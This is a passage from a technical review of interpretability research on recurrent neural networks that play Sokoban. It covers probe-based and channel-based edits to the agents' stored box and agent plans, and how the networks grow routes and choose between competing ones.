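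A more direct test of the proposal would be to make an agent-only edit to the middle layer and then read all three layers at each tick. If the conflict check lies between the middle and top layers, the box arrow should change first in the top layer. A useful control would be a level where the corridor has a second entrance, so that pushing the box onto the mouth target does no harm. The network should be able to keep that push and send the agent in through the second entrance.

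### After the first push

The edit covers one or two squares and ends as soon as the outer box moves. In the small level, 14 of the 18 moves remain at that point. The agent still has to enter the corridor, push the far box, come back out and bring the first box round to the mouth. The edit includes none of these later pushes and, unlike in the detour experiments, no NEVER vectors remain in place to steer them.

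Some of the added vector may remain in the cell state after the edit stops, but at a retention of 0.8 per tick, only about 4% would be left after five moves. This remainder probably has little effect on the later part of the solution.

The rest of the solution requires more foresight when the corridor is longer. After the first push in the small level, the far box is three moves from its target, while bringing the outer box back to the mouth target takes eight. An agent that took the nearest reward would now choose correctly. If the corridor were ten squares longer, the far box would take 13 moves and the mouth target would again be the quicker reward, so a greedy agent could still seal the corridor. But by then the agent has had several moves' worth of extra ticks, and it gets three more ticks with each step along the corridor.

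As in the detour experiments, a successful edit changes the agent's route but not its goal. In these levels, however, the edited route is also better than the original. Once the outer box is out of the way, the agent has no reason to undo the change, so its success does not show whether it would follow an edited plan when a better one was available.

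## Redirecting boxes on hard levels

In the Cutoff levels, the edit pointed the agent towards a win, so it had nothing to gain by dropping the edit. On hard Boxoban levels, the FAR.AI group instead wrote directions that contradicted the agent's plan, checked whether the agent followed them, and looked at what it did once the editing stopped.

### Criticism of the toy levels

In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) first described how the FAR.AI agent plays with and without thinking steps. The group added probes and edits in later revisions of the paper, renamed *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They criticise the edits of Bush and colleagues for using toy levels and for simply adding a probe vector to the activations.

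The first objection matters because the agent has only one sensible alternative to the short route in a Box-Shortcut level, so an edit can succeed just by making the agent avoid that route. A hard Boxoban level has four boxes to place and no second solution built in. The agent solves only 42.8% of the hard levels even without edits, so many of the edited plans would have failed anyway.

The FAR.AI group therefore needed a measure that did not depend on finishing the level, so they checked whether the agent followed the direction they had written into its plan representation. This test works on any level, but success is weaker evidence of long-range planning than solving a whole level by the long route.

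### The smallest edit that reaches a given score

The additive edit changes every square by the same amount, regardless of the activations already there. The FAR.AI group instead chose a target score for the wanted direction and made the smallest change to the activations that would reach it. They call this target $\alpha$, the same letter used for the multiplier in the additive edit.

Let $h$ be the list of numbers that the probe reads at one square, and $p$ the probe's weights for the wanted direction, so that the direction's score is $h \cdot p$. If the score is already $\alpha$ or higher, nothing needs to change. Otherwise the edit has to add some vector $\delta$ that makes up the shortfall:

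$$\delta \cdot p = \alpha - h \cdot p$$

The dot product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths. Any $\delta$ that makes up the shortfall must therefore have a length of at least $(\alpha - h \cdot p)/\lVert p \rVert$, and only a vector pointing along $p$ is that short. Substituting $\delta = tp$ gives $t = (\alpha - h \cdot p)/\lVert p \rVert^2$. One formula covers both cases:

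$$h' = h + p\,\frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)}{\lVert p \rVert^2}$$

Take $p = (3, 4)$, $h = (1, 1)$ and $\alpha = 30$. The score starts at 7, which is 23 short of $\alpha$, and $\lVert p \rVert^2$ is 25. The edit adds $23/25 = 0.92$ times $p$, or $(2.76, 3.68)$, so $h' = (3.76, 4.68)$. The new score is $3 \times 3.76 + 4 \times 4.68 = 30$.

An additive edit with a multiplier of 1 would raise the score by 25, to 32, which is close to the minimal edit's result. But if the score had started at 29, the additive edit would have raised it to 54, while the minimal edit would have added only 1. Repeating the edits widens the gap, because additive edits can accumulate from one move to the next, whereas the minimal edit only replaces what the network has removed since the last edit.

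Raising one score may not be enough if another direction also scores highly on the same square, as in the earlier two-channel example, where DOWN only drew level with RIGHT. The FAR.AI group avoids such ties by also setting the scores of the competing directions to zero. If $q$ holds the weights for one competitor, the smallest change that does this is

$$h'' = h' - q\,\frac{h' \cdot q}{\lVert q \rVert^2}$$

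Suppose $q = (2, -1)$. At $h' = (3.76, 4.68)$ the competitor scores 2.84, and removing that score leaves about $(2.62, 5.25)$. The wanted direction now scores 28.9 instead of 30, because $p$ and $q$ are not quite perpendicular. Getting exactly 30 for the wanted direction and 0 for the competitor requires solving for both together, which gives about $(2.73, 5.45)$.

The result still depends on $\alpha$, since the edit has no effect when $\alpha$ is too low and makes the agent move at random when it is too high. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the best, so their scores are for the edit at its most effective.

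### Average and best-case scores

At any point, a box or the agent could move in three directions other than the one it actually takes. The researchers tried all three. The average score is the share of these attempts in which the agent followed the edit. The best-case score is the share of cases in which it followed at least one of the three edits.

| Plan edited | Average (%) | Best-case (%) |
|---|---|---|
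| Box directions | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Agent directions | 7.1 | 20.7 |

An earlier revision of the paper gave 43.7% and 77.8% for box directions, and the same figures as here for agent directions.

The group introduced the best-case score because some of the directions they wrote would have lost the level. The small board from the beginning shows how much difference this can make:

```
######
#@   #
# B  #
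#   T#
######
```

Suppose the agent plans to push the box right, so the alternatives are up, left and down. Pushing it up would put it against the top wall, and pushing it left would put it against the left wall. Neither wall has a target along it, so only pushing the box down keeps the level solvable. An agent that followed every edit except those that make the level unsolvable would score 33% on average across the three alternatives, but 100% in the best case.

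Some alternative pushes are illegal. A box due to slide along a wall can otherwise only be pushed back the way it came. If the average includes such cases, as trying all three directions suggests, even an agent that followed every legal redirection would score well below 100%.

The best-case score therefore measures only whether an edit can send the box in at least one other direction, which it can in about five cases out of six. The average score is the relevant one for sending the box in a particular direction, which succeeds about half the time.

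Three attempts would give a higher box score than one even if failures were pure chance, so the gap between the two scores is not a reliable measure of how often the agent refuses a losing push. If each attempt had an independent 49.3% chance of working, at least one of the three would work in $1 - 0.507^3$, or 87%, of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% observed. The scores are compatible with an agent that screens out deadlocks, but also with an edit that works about half the time for unrelated reasons.

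### Why the agent's own steps are harder to redirect

The low scores for agent directions seem to contradict the detour experiments, in which Bush and colleagues redirected the agent more reliably than the boxes.

Most of the difference probably comes from when the researchers made the edits. In *Path Channels*, Taufeeque and colleagues note that the agent plan affects the next move only when the agent is not pushing a box; during a push, the box plan determines it. Their test of agent-plan edits included pushes, and if the probe scores do too, many of the attempts had little chance of working. In an Agent-Shortcut level, the agent has to walk some distance before it reaches any box, so the edits act while the agent plan controls its moves. These edits also block the whole short path instead of changing one square.

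The edited agent matched the direction written into its plan only 7.1% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if it picked one of the four moves at random. When an edit failed, the agent most likely made the move it had already planned rather than moving at random.

When an edit to the agent plan worked at all, it almost always worked for only one of the three directions. The agent's best-case score was 20.7%, just under the maximum of 21.3% (three times the average) that it would have reached if no case had more than one workable direction. For boxes, the same arithmetic gives an average of about 1.8 workable directions in the cases where at least one worked.

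Garriga-Alonso and colleagues consider the box directions the most important part of the plan, although a complete plan also needs the order in which to move the boxes and the agent's walks between them. Their probes for the next box and the next target influenced behaviour even less than the agent-direction probe did.

The probes may account for some of the failures. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the probes give weight to channels that only happen to correlate with the plan, so part of each edit changes the wrong channels. Editing selected channels directly worked better.

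### Pushes that would trap a box

The agent often does not push a box against a wall when the box could no longer reach a target from there. One explanation is that the network detects that the push would be a mistake and blocks it. If so, the plan has to pass some kind of check before the agent acts on it, and editing the plan does not bypass that check.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also suggest that the network may simply be malfunctioning. Their edit leaves the old arrows in place on every other square, so the edited state may be one that never occurs in ordinary play.

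Something similar can happen without an edit. On one medium-difficulty training level, the agent tries to put two boxes on the same target. It pushes one box on, pushes it off to make room for the other, and repeats this indefinitely. The group compares this to Sussman's anomaly, a classic planning problem in which a planner that works on two subgoals separately keeps undoing one to achieve the other. The group rarely saw such cases, but this one shows that the network does not always resolve a conflict in its plan.

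The two explanations make different predictions on the small board above. Pushing the box either up or down moves it against a wall and contradicts the planned push to the right, but only the bottom wall has a target along it. If contradictory arrows cause the failures, the up and down edits should fail about equally often. If the network rejects bad pushes, it should follow the down edit and ignore the up edit. A proper experiment would use many such pairs and balance them for how far the agent has to walk to make each push.

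The agent's later moves would also help show whether it rejected a bad push or its network malfunctioned. If it rejected the push, it should carry on with a sensible plan and solve the level about as often as it does without an edit. If its network malfunctioned, it should wander, repeat positions or lose levels that it normally solves.

In a third test, a researcher could remove the contradiction by writing a complete plan around the losing push, including the agent's walk to the right side of the box and the box's later movement along the wall. If the agent still didn't make the push, conflict with the old arrows could no longer explain why. If it did make the push, the result would be harder to interpret, because the larger edit might have overwhelmed a check that normally works.

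Some evidence from inside the network supports the first explanation. The network uses negative values to erase blocked paths, and Taufeeque and colleagues mention "deadlock prevention heuristics" as another use of these values in the channels for imminent moves. So the network seems to have some machinery that works against losing pushes. They did not test whether this machinery causes the refusals after an edit. One test would be to block the negative values around a box, write the losing direction again and see whether the agent now makes the push.

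Even a real refusal need not involve much foresight. A box against a wall with no target along it is a deadlock recognisable from that wall alone. A network could learn to avoid such obvious traps by habit, without comparing where two plans lead. The Cutoff levels, which Bush and colleagues' agent never solved without thinking steps, require more than recognising deadlocks of this kind.

### What happens when the editing stops

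The most important result is that the agent followed a suboptimal, non-fatal plan while the FAR.AI group kept editing. Once they stopped, it switched to a better plan of its own in most cases, though the group gives no exact rate.

The detour experiments could not have shown this because they used sustained NEVER vectors, and an agent can act on an altered plan for several moves without being committed to it.

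An appendix gives three toy examples of this. The agent drops the edited plan in one and keeps to it in the other two.

The agent abandons the edited plan in a level that is almost empty. The researchers used the box-direction probe to edit a winding route into the network during the first four steps. The agent followed this route while the edits lasted, but on the fifth step, without them, it planned a simpler route with fewer turns and took that instead.

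Changing a box's direction in Sokoban takes extra moves because the agent has to walk round the box. In open space, each right-angle turn adds two moves. If a target lies three squares to the right of a box and three below it, every direct route takes six pushes, but a staircase with five turns adds ten moves, while a route with one turn adds two. At the FAR.AI agent's penalty of 0.1 per step, the staircase's eight extra moves reduce the total reward by 0.8, almost as much as the agent gets for putting a box on a target.

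By the fifth step, the forced moves have changed where the box and the agent are, so the network has to plan the new route from those positions rather than simply restore its original plan.

The outcome is different when there is no better plan to return to. Another of the toy levels has a single box next to a target and two equally good ways for the agent to reach it. This is an invented level of the same kind:

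```
#######
#  @  #
# ### #
# ### #
#     #
###B###
###T###
#######
```

The agent can go round the block on either side, and both routes take seven steps and then one push. In the published level, the unedited agent takes three steps to the right, returns to its starting square and then takes the left-hand route. In the level above, this detour would bring the total to 14 moves instead of 8. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues report that the decoded agent path was still growing towards the box during the first three moves, and that the agent turned round after the path reached the box.

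The researchers then wrote in the arrows for one of the two paths, on the first step only. When they wrote in the right-hand path, the agent went right and kept going, and when they wrote in the left-hand path, it went left without the false start. So a single edit can commit the agent to one of two equally good plans.

The edit did more than influence the agent's first move. The unedited agent also started by going right but turned back, even though the right-hand path was clearly shorter after three steps, so being well along a path was not enough to keep the agent on it. The single edit seems to have left something in the network's state that kept the agent on the path, though the evidence comes from one small level.

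The group also built a level with two equally good routes for a box. On this level, editing the agent plan no longer worked, but editing the box plan made the agent commit to one route. This fits the scores on hard levels, where the box plan had much more influence than the agent plan.

In the three examples, the network may be comparing plans, dropping the worse one and keeping the edited one if no other plan is better. But it might also drop a plan without comparing it with another.

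An edited arrow may last only if the network keeps rebuilding it. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average value at the first tick of every step, and the agent's performance fell by 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state, the agent solved no levels. Most of what this agent carries from one step to the next therefore seems to pass through the hidden state, which the network recomputes on every tick. An edited arrow that the network's weights do not support could fade within a few ticks.

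The same analysis also found that the connections that extend a planned route straight ahead are stronger than those that make it turn. A network rebuilding its plan from the board after losing the edited arrows would tend to produce a straighter route, even if it never compared route lengths. In the almost empty level, the straighter route was also the quicker one, so the example cannot separate the two explanations. A level in which the quickest route has more turns than a slower one could separate them. If the agent switched from the slower, straighter route to the quicker one after the editing stopped, a preference for straight lines could not be the reason.

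## Editing the channels that store the plan

All the edits so far used a probe, which spreads each change across every number it reads at a square. In *Path Channels*, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected the FAR.AI agent's hidden state by hand, one channel at a time, and found that single channels hold the arrows. They could then rewrite the plan by changing only those channels.

### One channel, one direction

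The hidden state has 96 channels, 32 in each of the three layers, and every channel holds one number per square. In a path channel, a strong value on a square means that a box, or the agent, will later move off that square in the channel's direction. On this invented board, the quickest solution pushes the box down twice and then right twice:

```
board        box-down channel    box-right channel
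######
# @  #        0  0  0  0          0  0  0  0
# B  #        0  1  0  0          0  0  0  0
#    #        0  1  0  0          0  0  0  0
#   T#        0  0  0  0          0  1  1  0
######
```

A researcher can read the box plan by looking at which channels are active on which squares, but several details complicate this. Several channels share each direction, their values vary continuously, and some mark a planned push with a negative number. According to the offsets in the paper's appendix, four of the 20 box channels line up exactly with the board, and the other 16 are one square off, upwards, to the left or diagonally.

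| Group | Channels |
|---|---|
| Box movement, one direction each | 20 |
| Agent movement, one direction each | 10 |
| Combined path, two or more directions | 29 |
| **All path channels** | **59** |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Next action, across the whole board | 4 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |
| **All other channels** | **37** |

Labels assigned by eye can be wrong, so the researchers checked them with a linear regression that predicted each channel's activity from the current board and the moves still to come. For the box channels, the predictions correlated with the real activity at 66% on average, compared with 21% when the regression used the board alone. For the agent channels, the figures were 51% and 13%. These channels therefore carry much information about the coming moves that the current board does not show directly.

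### Two pushes from the same square

Two boxes may pass through the same square at different times, the first moving right and the second moving down. The box plan shows only the first push, but the network can store both because it has short-term channels for roughly the next ten steps and long-term channels for moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Seven of the 20 box channels are long-term, with at least one for each direction.

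| Channel on the shared square | Before the push right | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term right | Active | Inactive |
| Short-term down | Suppressed | Active |
| Long-term down | Active | Fading |

The changeover depends on the gate $j$ in the LSTM update, $c' = f \odot c + i \odot j$. While the push right is pending, the short-term right channel drives $j$ towards zero in the short-term down channel. The long-term down channel keeps sending its signal, but hardly any of it gets through. With the old memory left out, invented values of $i = o = 0.9$ and $j = 0.05$ give a hidden state of

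$$h' = 0.9 \times \tanh(0.9 \times 0.05) \approx 0.04$$

When the agent pushes the first box off the square, it steps onto that square. The agent's new position makes the encoder produce a signal with the opposite sign to the plan, which erases the arrow the agent has just used. The suppression then stops. If $j$ rises to 0.9, $h'$ rises to about 0.60, and DOWN becomes the active short-term plan. On average, the long-term channels then fade in every direction except up.

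Editing the short-term channels should therefore change the next push from a square, while editing the long-term channels should change a later one. Taufeeque and colleagues scored their edits only on the agent's next move, so they did not test whether a push written into a long-term channel would happen ten or more steps later.

### Removing the memory

To find out which channels carry the plan from one step to the next, the researchers reset chosen channels to zero and recomputed them from the previous board. This gave the channels plausible values but erased what they had stored over earlier steps. The researchers measured the effect on medium levels, of which the unedited agent solves 76.6%.

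| Channels that lost their memory | Fall in solve rate | Levels still solved, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% ± 2.8 | 32% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% ± 1.9 | 69% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% ± 2.4 | 45% |

The falls are relative to the unedited solve rate, and the last column applies them to 76.6%. The random set of path channels controls for the number of channels edited, since editing 59 might do more damage than editing 37 simply because there are more of them. With equal numbers, removing the memory of path channels still did about four times as much damage.

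This is good evidence that the agent relies on the path channels to remember its plan, but it does not show that the other channels are unimportant. The network can recompute the target positions from the board and the next action from the path channels, so the channels that hold them don't need much memory. This test would do almost no harm to the next-action channels, even though the edits show that they determine nearly every move.

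### Rewriting the next move

To test the edits, Taufeeque and colleagues collected 10,000 transitions, each a single move from one position to the next. They used the channels' labels to write in a different move, then checked whether the agent made that move.

| Channels edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Next action, across the whole board | 99.7 ± 0.2 |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9 ± 0.4 |
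| Box and agent movement together | 88.1 ± 1.9 |
| Box movement | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
| Agent movement | 53.2 ± 2.1 |

The scores near 99% are the least informative about planning. To see why, take the board above, where the agent stands over a box that it is about to push down:

1. The box-down channel is active on the box's square. An agent-down channel copies this activity one square higher, where the agent has to stand to make the push.
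2. The next-action channels at the agent's square pick out the move that applies there. The one for down becomes active, partly because the network subtracts box-movement activity from agent-movement activity.
3. The other four next-action channels take the strongest of these values and spread it across the whole board.
4. The output head reads those four channels, and the agent steps down.

An edit at the third stage changes a move the network has already chosen. An agent that picked every move by habit would also need to store its chosen move before acting, and an edit there would work just as well. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the 99.7% as a state-of-the-art score compared with earlier probe edits, but most of those edits changed the plan, while this one changes the move that results from it.

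Editing the box channels is a better test because the change has to pass through all the later stages before the agent moves. It does so 86.3% of the time. Also editing the agent channels raises this rate by only 1.8 percentage points, which is within the margins of error.

The agent channels are harder to judge because the test included pushes, during which they do not control the move. If 60% of the transitions were walking and the edits never worked during a push, an overall score of 53.2% would mean 89% success while walking. But an edit that made the agent move at random could also score about this well, because the researchers counted success on any of the alternative moves. Three independent attempts, each with a one-in-four chance, would succeed in $1 - 0.75^3$, or 58%, of cases. Separate scores for walking and pushing would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

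Even the box score concerns only the next move. To test the stored route on the example board, researchers would leave the box's current square unedited and write RIGHT one square below it. If the agent then pushed the box down once, walked round it and pushed it right, the edit would have changed a later push.

### Are channels better than probes?

The channel scores are comparable to the best-case probe scores from the hard levels, 82.5% for box directions and 20.7% for agent directions, because both count success with any alternative move. The average probe scores use a stricter criterion, and Taufeeque and colleagues report no equivalent for the channels. The published scores therefore show that channel edits can nearly always send a box in a different direction, but not how often they can send it in a specific one.

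For boxes, the channels score 3.8 points higher than the probe, but their intervals overlap (84.2 to 88.4 for the channels and 80.0 to 85.0 for the probe). If both are independent 95% intervals, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.3 points, only slightly smaller than the difference itself. The two tests may also have used different levels, because the probe scores come from the hard set and the later paper uses medium levels unless it states otherwise. The levels alone could explain a gap this small, so it is not good evidence that editing the channels works better than using the probe to edit the box plan.

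For the agent's own moves, the channel score is more than two and a half times the probe score. The difference in levels between the two sets could explain this gap only if the agent spent a far larger share of its steps walking in one set than in the other. Editing the channels directly therefore seems to be a real improvement for these moves.

### "Predictive, not causal"

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes found a "predictive, not causal representation", because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

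As an invented example, suppose a path channel and an idle channel always have the same value in ordinary play. Either one predicts the next push, so a probe might weight them equally, at $(1, 1)$. When both channels are at 1, the probe's score is 2. The smallest edit that raises the score to 6 adds 2 to each channel, which brings the path channel to 3. Adding the full increase of 4 to the path channel alone would have brought it to 5. If the agent changes its push only when the path channel reaches 4, the probe edit fails. Raising the target score to 8 makes the edit succeed, but it also adds 3 to the idle channel, which has no effect on the push.

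The probe in this example is causal, but it wastes half of each edit on the wrong channels. In a real network, changing those channels might also disturb other computations. This supports Taufeeque and colleagues' explanation for the lower probe scores, but not the stronger claim that the probes' representation is not causal.

The detour experiments also count against the stronger claim. In them, Bush and colleagues used probe vectors to change whole routes in levels that the agent still solved. Editing with the FAR.AI group's own box probe redirected boxes almost as often as editing the channels did. In their earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues treated that result as strong evidence that the network represents its plan causally. The agent-direction probe fits the claim better, since it predicted moves fairly well but editing with it rarely changed them.

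The displaced channels may be part of the problem. A probe that reads a single position takes every channel's value at that position. If a channel's values are stored one square too high, the value there describes the square below. On a straight route, the two squares usually have the same arrow, so the channel still helps the probe predict it. But writing to the channel at that position changes the plan for the square below. A probe edit can therefore fail on a path channel much as it does on an idle one.

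This seems to be less of a problem in Bush and colleagues' agent, because their probe barely improved when it could also read the neighbouring squares. That might be one reason simply adding probe vectors worked so well on their agent.

To separate these causes, the researchers could remove the box probe's weights on everything except the path channels and repeat the edits, then correct for the displacement and repeat them again. If the first change improved the scores, the idle channels would be the cause, and if only the second did, the displacement would be.

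A linear probe predicts the next move only about as well as a single channel does. In the appendix to their earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues identified the four board-wide next-action channels. The channel for left predicted the move with an F1 of 85.1, against 85.0 for a linear probe on the hidden state, and for right the figures were 91.7 and 92.2. They also trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into separate, interpretable features, but the resulting next-move features scored on average 5.9 points of F1 lower than the channels.

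### Other training runs, networks and games

Every channel edit score comes from one trained network. To see whether other networks develop the same channels, Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC(3,3) agents trained from different random starting points. They labelled these agents' channels automatically instead of by hand, and gave a channel a label only if its AUC for a given move was above 0.95. The AUC is the chance that the channel is more active on a square where the move will happen than on one where it will not.

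All four networks passed this test. Each had 21 to 28 box channels, 6 to 8 agent channels, 2 to 5 long-term channels, and most or all of the next-action channels. These counts are approximate, because on the original network the automatic test found 31 box channels where the researchers had labelled 20 by hand, and its F1 for finding box and agent channels was 73.7%. The paper presents its findings as replicating on these four networks. This holds for the channels and the connections between them, but the paper reports no edits to these networks, so the evidence that the channels control behaviour has not been replicated in the same way.

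Bush and colleagues' probe edits also steered DRC(1,9), DRC(9,1) and a 24-block ResNet. Not all of these agents were strong players. DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels, and DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%. In DRC(9,1), the probes reliably decoded the box plan only at layers six to eight and the agent plan only at the last two layers, so the plan need not be present in every layer of a network.

In their earlier paper, the FAR.AI group also decoded plans from two other networks but reported no edit scores for them. One is DRC(1,1), which has a single recurrent layer that runs once per move. Its box probe reached an F1 of 72.3 and was weaker at predicting distant pushes. The other is a nine-block ResNet. A probe on all its layers reached 84.5, while the best single layer gave only 63.9, which suggests that different layers hold different parts of the plan. In their introduction, Taufeeque and colleagues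 call the ResNet's plan representation causal, but their results for it come from decoding alone.

In the most recent extension, *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) studied how many layers a recurrent network needs. They applied Bush and colleagues' probing method to four Sokoban agents with one, two, four and eight recurrent layers, each running its layers only once per move. On 906 levels that all four agents solved, they set each probe so that about 93% of the arrows it predicted were correct, then measured how much of the agent's future path the probe recovered. The four-layer agent started with a more complete plan than the two-layer agent, which caught up within a few moves. The one-layer agent narrowed its gap to the eight-layer agent but didn't close it.

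This fits the idea that a shallow network can keep planning while it plays. But Anokhin and colleagues decoded only the agent's moves, not the box plan, and made no edits. Their result shows when information about future moves becomes decodable, but not whether these agents act on it.

The evidence from another game is weaker still. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) agent on Mini PacMan, in which it eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They found little sign that the agent represented a plan as they had defined it for Sokoban. Limiting the definition to the next 16 steps worked better, though a probe reading one position more easily recovered which squares the agent would visit than which directions it would take. They call these results very preliminary and made no edits.

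| Networks | Decoded | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3), Bush and colleagues | Box and agent plans | With probes |
| DRC(3,3), FAR.AI | Box and agent plans | With probes and by channel |
| Four more DRC(3,3) agents, FAR.AI | Path channels | No |
| DRC(1,9), DRC(9,1) and 24-block ResNet, Bush and colleagues | Box and agent plans | With probes |
| DRC(1,1) and nine-block ResNet, FAR.AI | Box plan | No |
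| Four recurrent agents, Anokhin and colleagues | Agent moves | No |
| DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, Bush and colleagues | Squares visited in the next 16 steps | No |

All of these networks are convolutional and keep a grid that matches the board, so it is natural for them to store an arrow on each square. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that a transformer, or an LSTM without the grid, might learn to plan differently. Such a network might have no single channel in which to write "push this box down from here".

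## Planting two partial routes at the start

The channel edits tested only the agent's next move. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of *Path Channels*, also tried a one-off edit to whole routes. They wrote most of each of two routes for the same box into the FAR.AI agent's starting hidden state, then let the network run. One route was almost twice as long as the other. In one of two versions of this experiment, the network kept the longer route and deleted the shorter one. How the network draws routes and chooses between them helps explain this result.

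### How a route grows

The encoder produces the first arrows. It has no nonlinearity, so its two convolutions and the gate weights that follow them combine into a single 9×9 kernel that maps the board image directly to a gate. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the kernels for the box channels respond to boxes and targets a few squares away. In a box-right channel, for example, they activate squares to the right of a box and to the left of a target. Short segments leading out of the box and into the target therefore appear almost at once.

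Other kernels, which the group calls plan extension kernels, connect the path channels to one another and then lengthen these segments. Some continue a route in a straight line, either forwards from a box or backwards from a target, and others turn it by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. Bush and colleagues had already seen routes grow from both ends in decoded plans, and these kernels could be how the network does this.

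The following numbers are illustrative. Each kernel gives the weights that a square applies to its own value (in the centre) and to those of its eight neighbours:

```
right to right        right to down
0    0    0           0    0    0
0.8  1    0           0.3  0    0
0    0    0           0    0    0
```

Suppose a row of three squares has a box on the left, and the box-right channel is active only there:

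```
                 before           after one update
box-right        1   0   0        1   0.8   0
box-down         0   0   0        0   0.3   0
```

The middle square receives 0.8 × 1 in the box-right channel, because a box pushed right from the first square would arrive there and could keep going. It also receives 0.3 × 1 in the box-down channel, because the box could turn down there instead. After another update, the right-hand square receives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in the box-right channel. A kernel that grows a route backwards from a target would have its 0.8 to the right of the centre instead of the left.

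In the trained network, too, the straight weights are larger than the turning ones, so a route tends to run straight until something stops it. The encoder and the channels that mark fixed features of the board supply negative values at targets, boxes and walls, which keep a route from running past its end.

The clean pattern comes from averaging many kernels, and Taufeeque and colleagues note that most individual box-down kernels do not show it. The real update also passes through the LSTM gates.

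Each layer update can extend a route by one square. All three layers have path channels, so a route can grow by several squares before each move. On a 20×20 level, the routes had extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target by the first tick of the second step.

Activity also fades as a route gets longer, much as 0.8 became 0.64 in the example. This causes problems on large boards. The researchers could test the network on such boards by replacing its output head with a small probe. In one family of levels, the agent has to push boxes up and down a series of parallel lanes. The network solved these levels only up to 15×15. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, it solved them up to 25×25.

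This supports the idea that fading limits route length, but it does not isolate the effect of the extension kernels, because the change also strengthened every other connection between hidden-state channels. Strengthening only the path-channel kernels worked less well.

### How one direction wins

A box can leave its square in only one direction at a time, so if two routes start from the same box, the network must select one of their first arrows. Negative weights between the short-term path channels make each direction on a square reduce the others, which Taufeeque and colleagues call a winner-takes-all mechanism. This mechanism leaves out the long-term channels, so it does not erase pushes planned for later.

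Even a small lead can decide the outcome. As an invented example, suppose two directions have values of 0.52 and 0.48, and each loses half of the other's value at every update:

| Update | Stronger direction | Weaker direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.13 | about 0 |

Both values fall here because the example leaves out the extension kernels, which would keep adding to the value of a direction that has a route behind it.

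The group demonstrated the mechanism on a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes appeared in the channels on the second tick, with similar values on the box's square. Down had a slight advantage because its channel reinforces itself more strongly than the right channel. Over the next two steps, the down channel suppressed the right arrow, and the route that started by going right disappeared.

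Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, and both routes stayed active. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, describe the altered network as unable to select the plan.

This is good evidence that the network needs those connections to choose between the two routes on this level. The connections between two directions may also include some of the kernels that turn a route, so the edit could have removed more than the inhibition. That probably matters little here, because straight segments from the box and the target will meet at the corner and can form an L-shaped route without a turning kernel.

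In their earlier probe paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found no evidence that the network represents several plans at once, and no mechanism for deciding between them. But on this level, the network briefly holds two routes before the inhibition removes one.

### Thirteen squares against seven

Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the network keeps whichever route it completes first, even if a shorter one exists. To test this, they used a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long on the left and one 7 squares long on the right. They wrote both routes into the starting hidden state but left out the last few squares of each.

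| Blank squares, long route | Blank squares, short route | Route that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Long (13 squares) |
| 3 | 2 | Short (7 squares) |

When both routes were two squares from completion, both reached the target, but the longer one arrived with higher activation. The researchers attribute this to the straight extension kernels. The winner-takes-all mechanism then removed the shorter route. Leaving one more square of the long route blank reversed the outcome.

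They conclude that the network tends to choose the valid route closer to completion, not the shorter one. In ordinary play, the shorter route is usually also closer to completion because it takes fewer updates to connect. If a route grows from both ends by one square per update, a 7-square route connects after about four updates and a 13-square route after about seven.

The training reward would favour the short route in both versions. Six extra pushes add 0.6 in step penalties for the FAR.AI agent, and the discount reduces the value of finishing the level by about 17%. An agent that compared the two routes by expected reward would still choose the shorter one when the longer one had been written in up to the same distance from the target. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the values in the path channels do not capture a route's length at all, and that the preference for short routes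 comes entirely from how the extension kernels grow them.

The two results show that neither the number of arrows written in nor the share of the route completed decided the outcome. The long route had more arrows both times (11 and then 10, against 5) and more of its length was complete (85% and then 77%, against 71%), yet it did not win both times.

Activation strength alone could explain both results, even if finishing first has no separate effect. Suppose a route keeps 80% of its strength with each new square, and the long route's arrows start out 10% stronger. With two squares missing from each, the long route arrives at 0.70 and the short one at 0.64. With three missing from the long route, it arrives at 0.56 and loses. To test whether finishing first also matters, the researchers could leave three squares of the long route blank again but write its other arrows strongly enough that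 it arrives with more activation than the short one. If it still lost, finishing first would have its own effect.

It is also unclear how the finish at the target affects the choice at the box. The two routes compete on the box's square, where their first arrows conflict. If a signal travels back along a route at one square per update, it has to cover 13 squares on the long route and 7 on the short one. When both routes connect at the same time, the short route's signal should reach the box first, yet the long route won. The network's board-wide averages and maxima might carry the signal faster, or the long route might already have been stronger at the box. Reading the channels on that square after every layer update would show when the long route became stronger.

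### How much one level can show

This demonstration covers a single level, in one network, with one change between the two versions. In the earlier example, down beat right only because its channel reinforces itself more, so differences between the channels could have affected this result too. A simple control would be to mirror the level so that the long route is on the right, similar to the mirrored detour levels of Bush and colleagues.

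Taufeeque and colleagues also report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle's shape, can change which plan the network chooses, for reasons they cannot explain. A one-square change to the planted route might have a similar effect. The researchers' explanation would be more convincing if they varied the number of missing squares across many levels and the network's choice of route changed where the explanation predicts.

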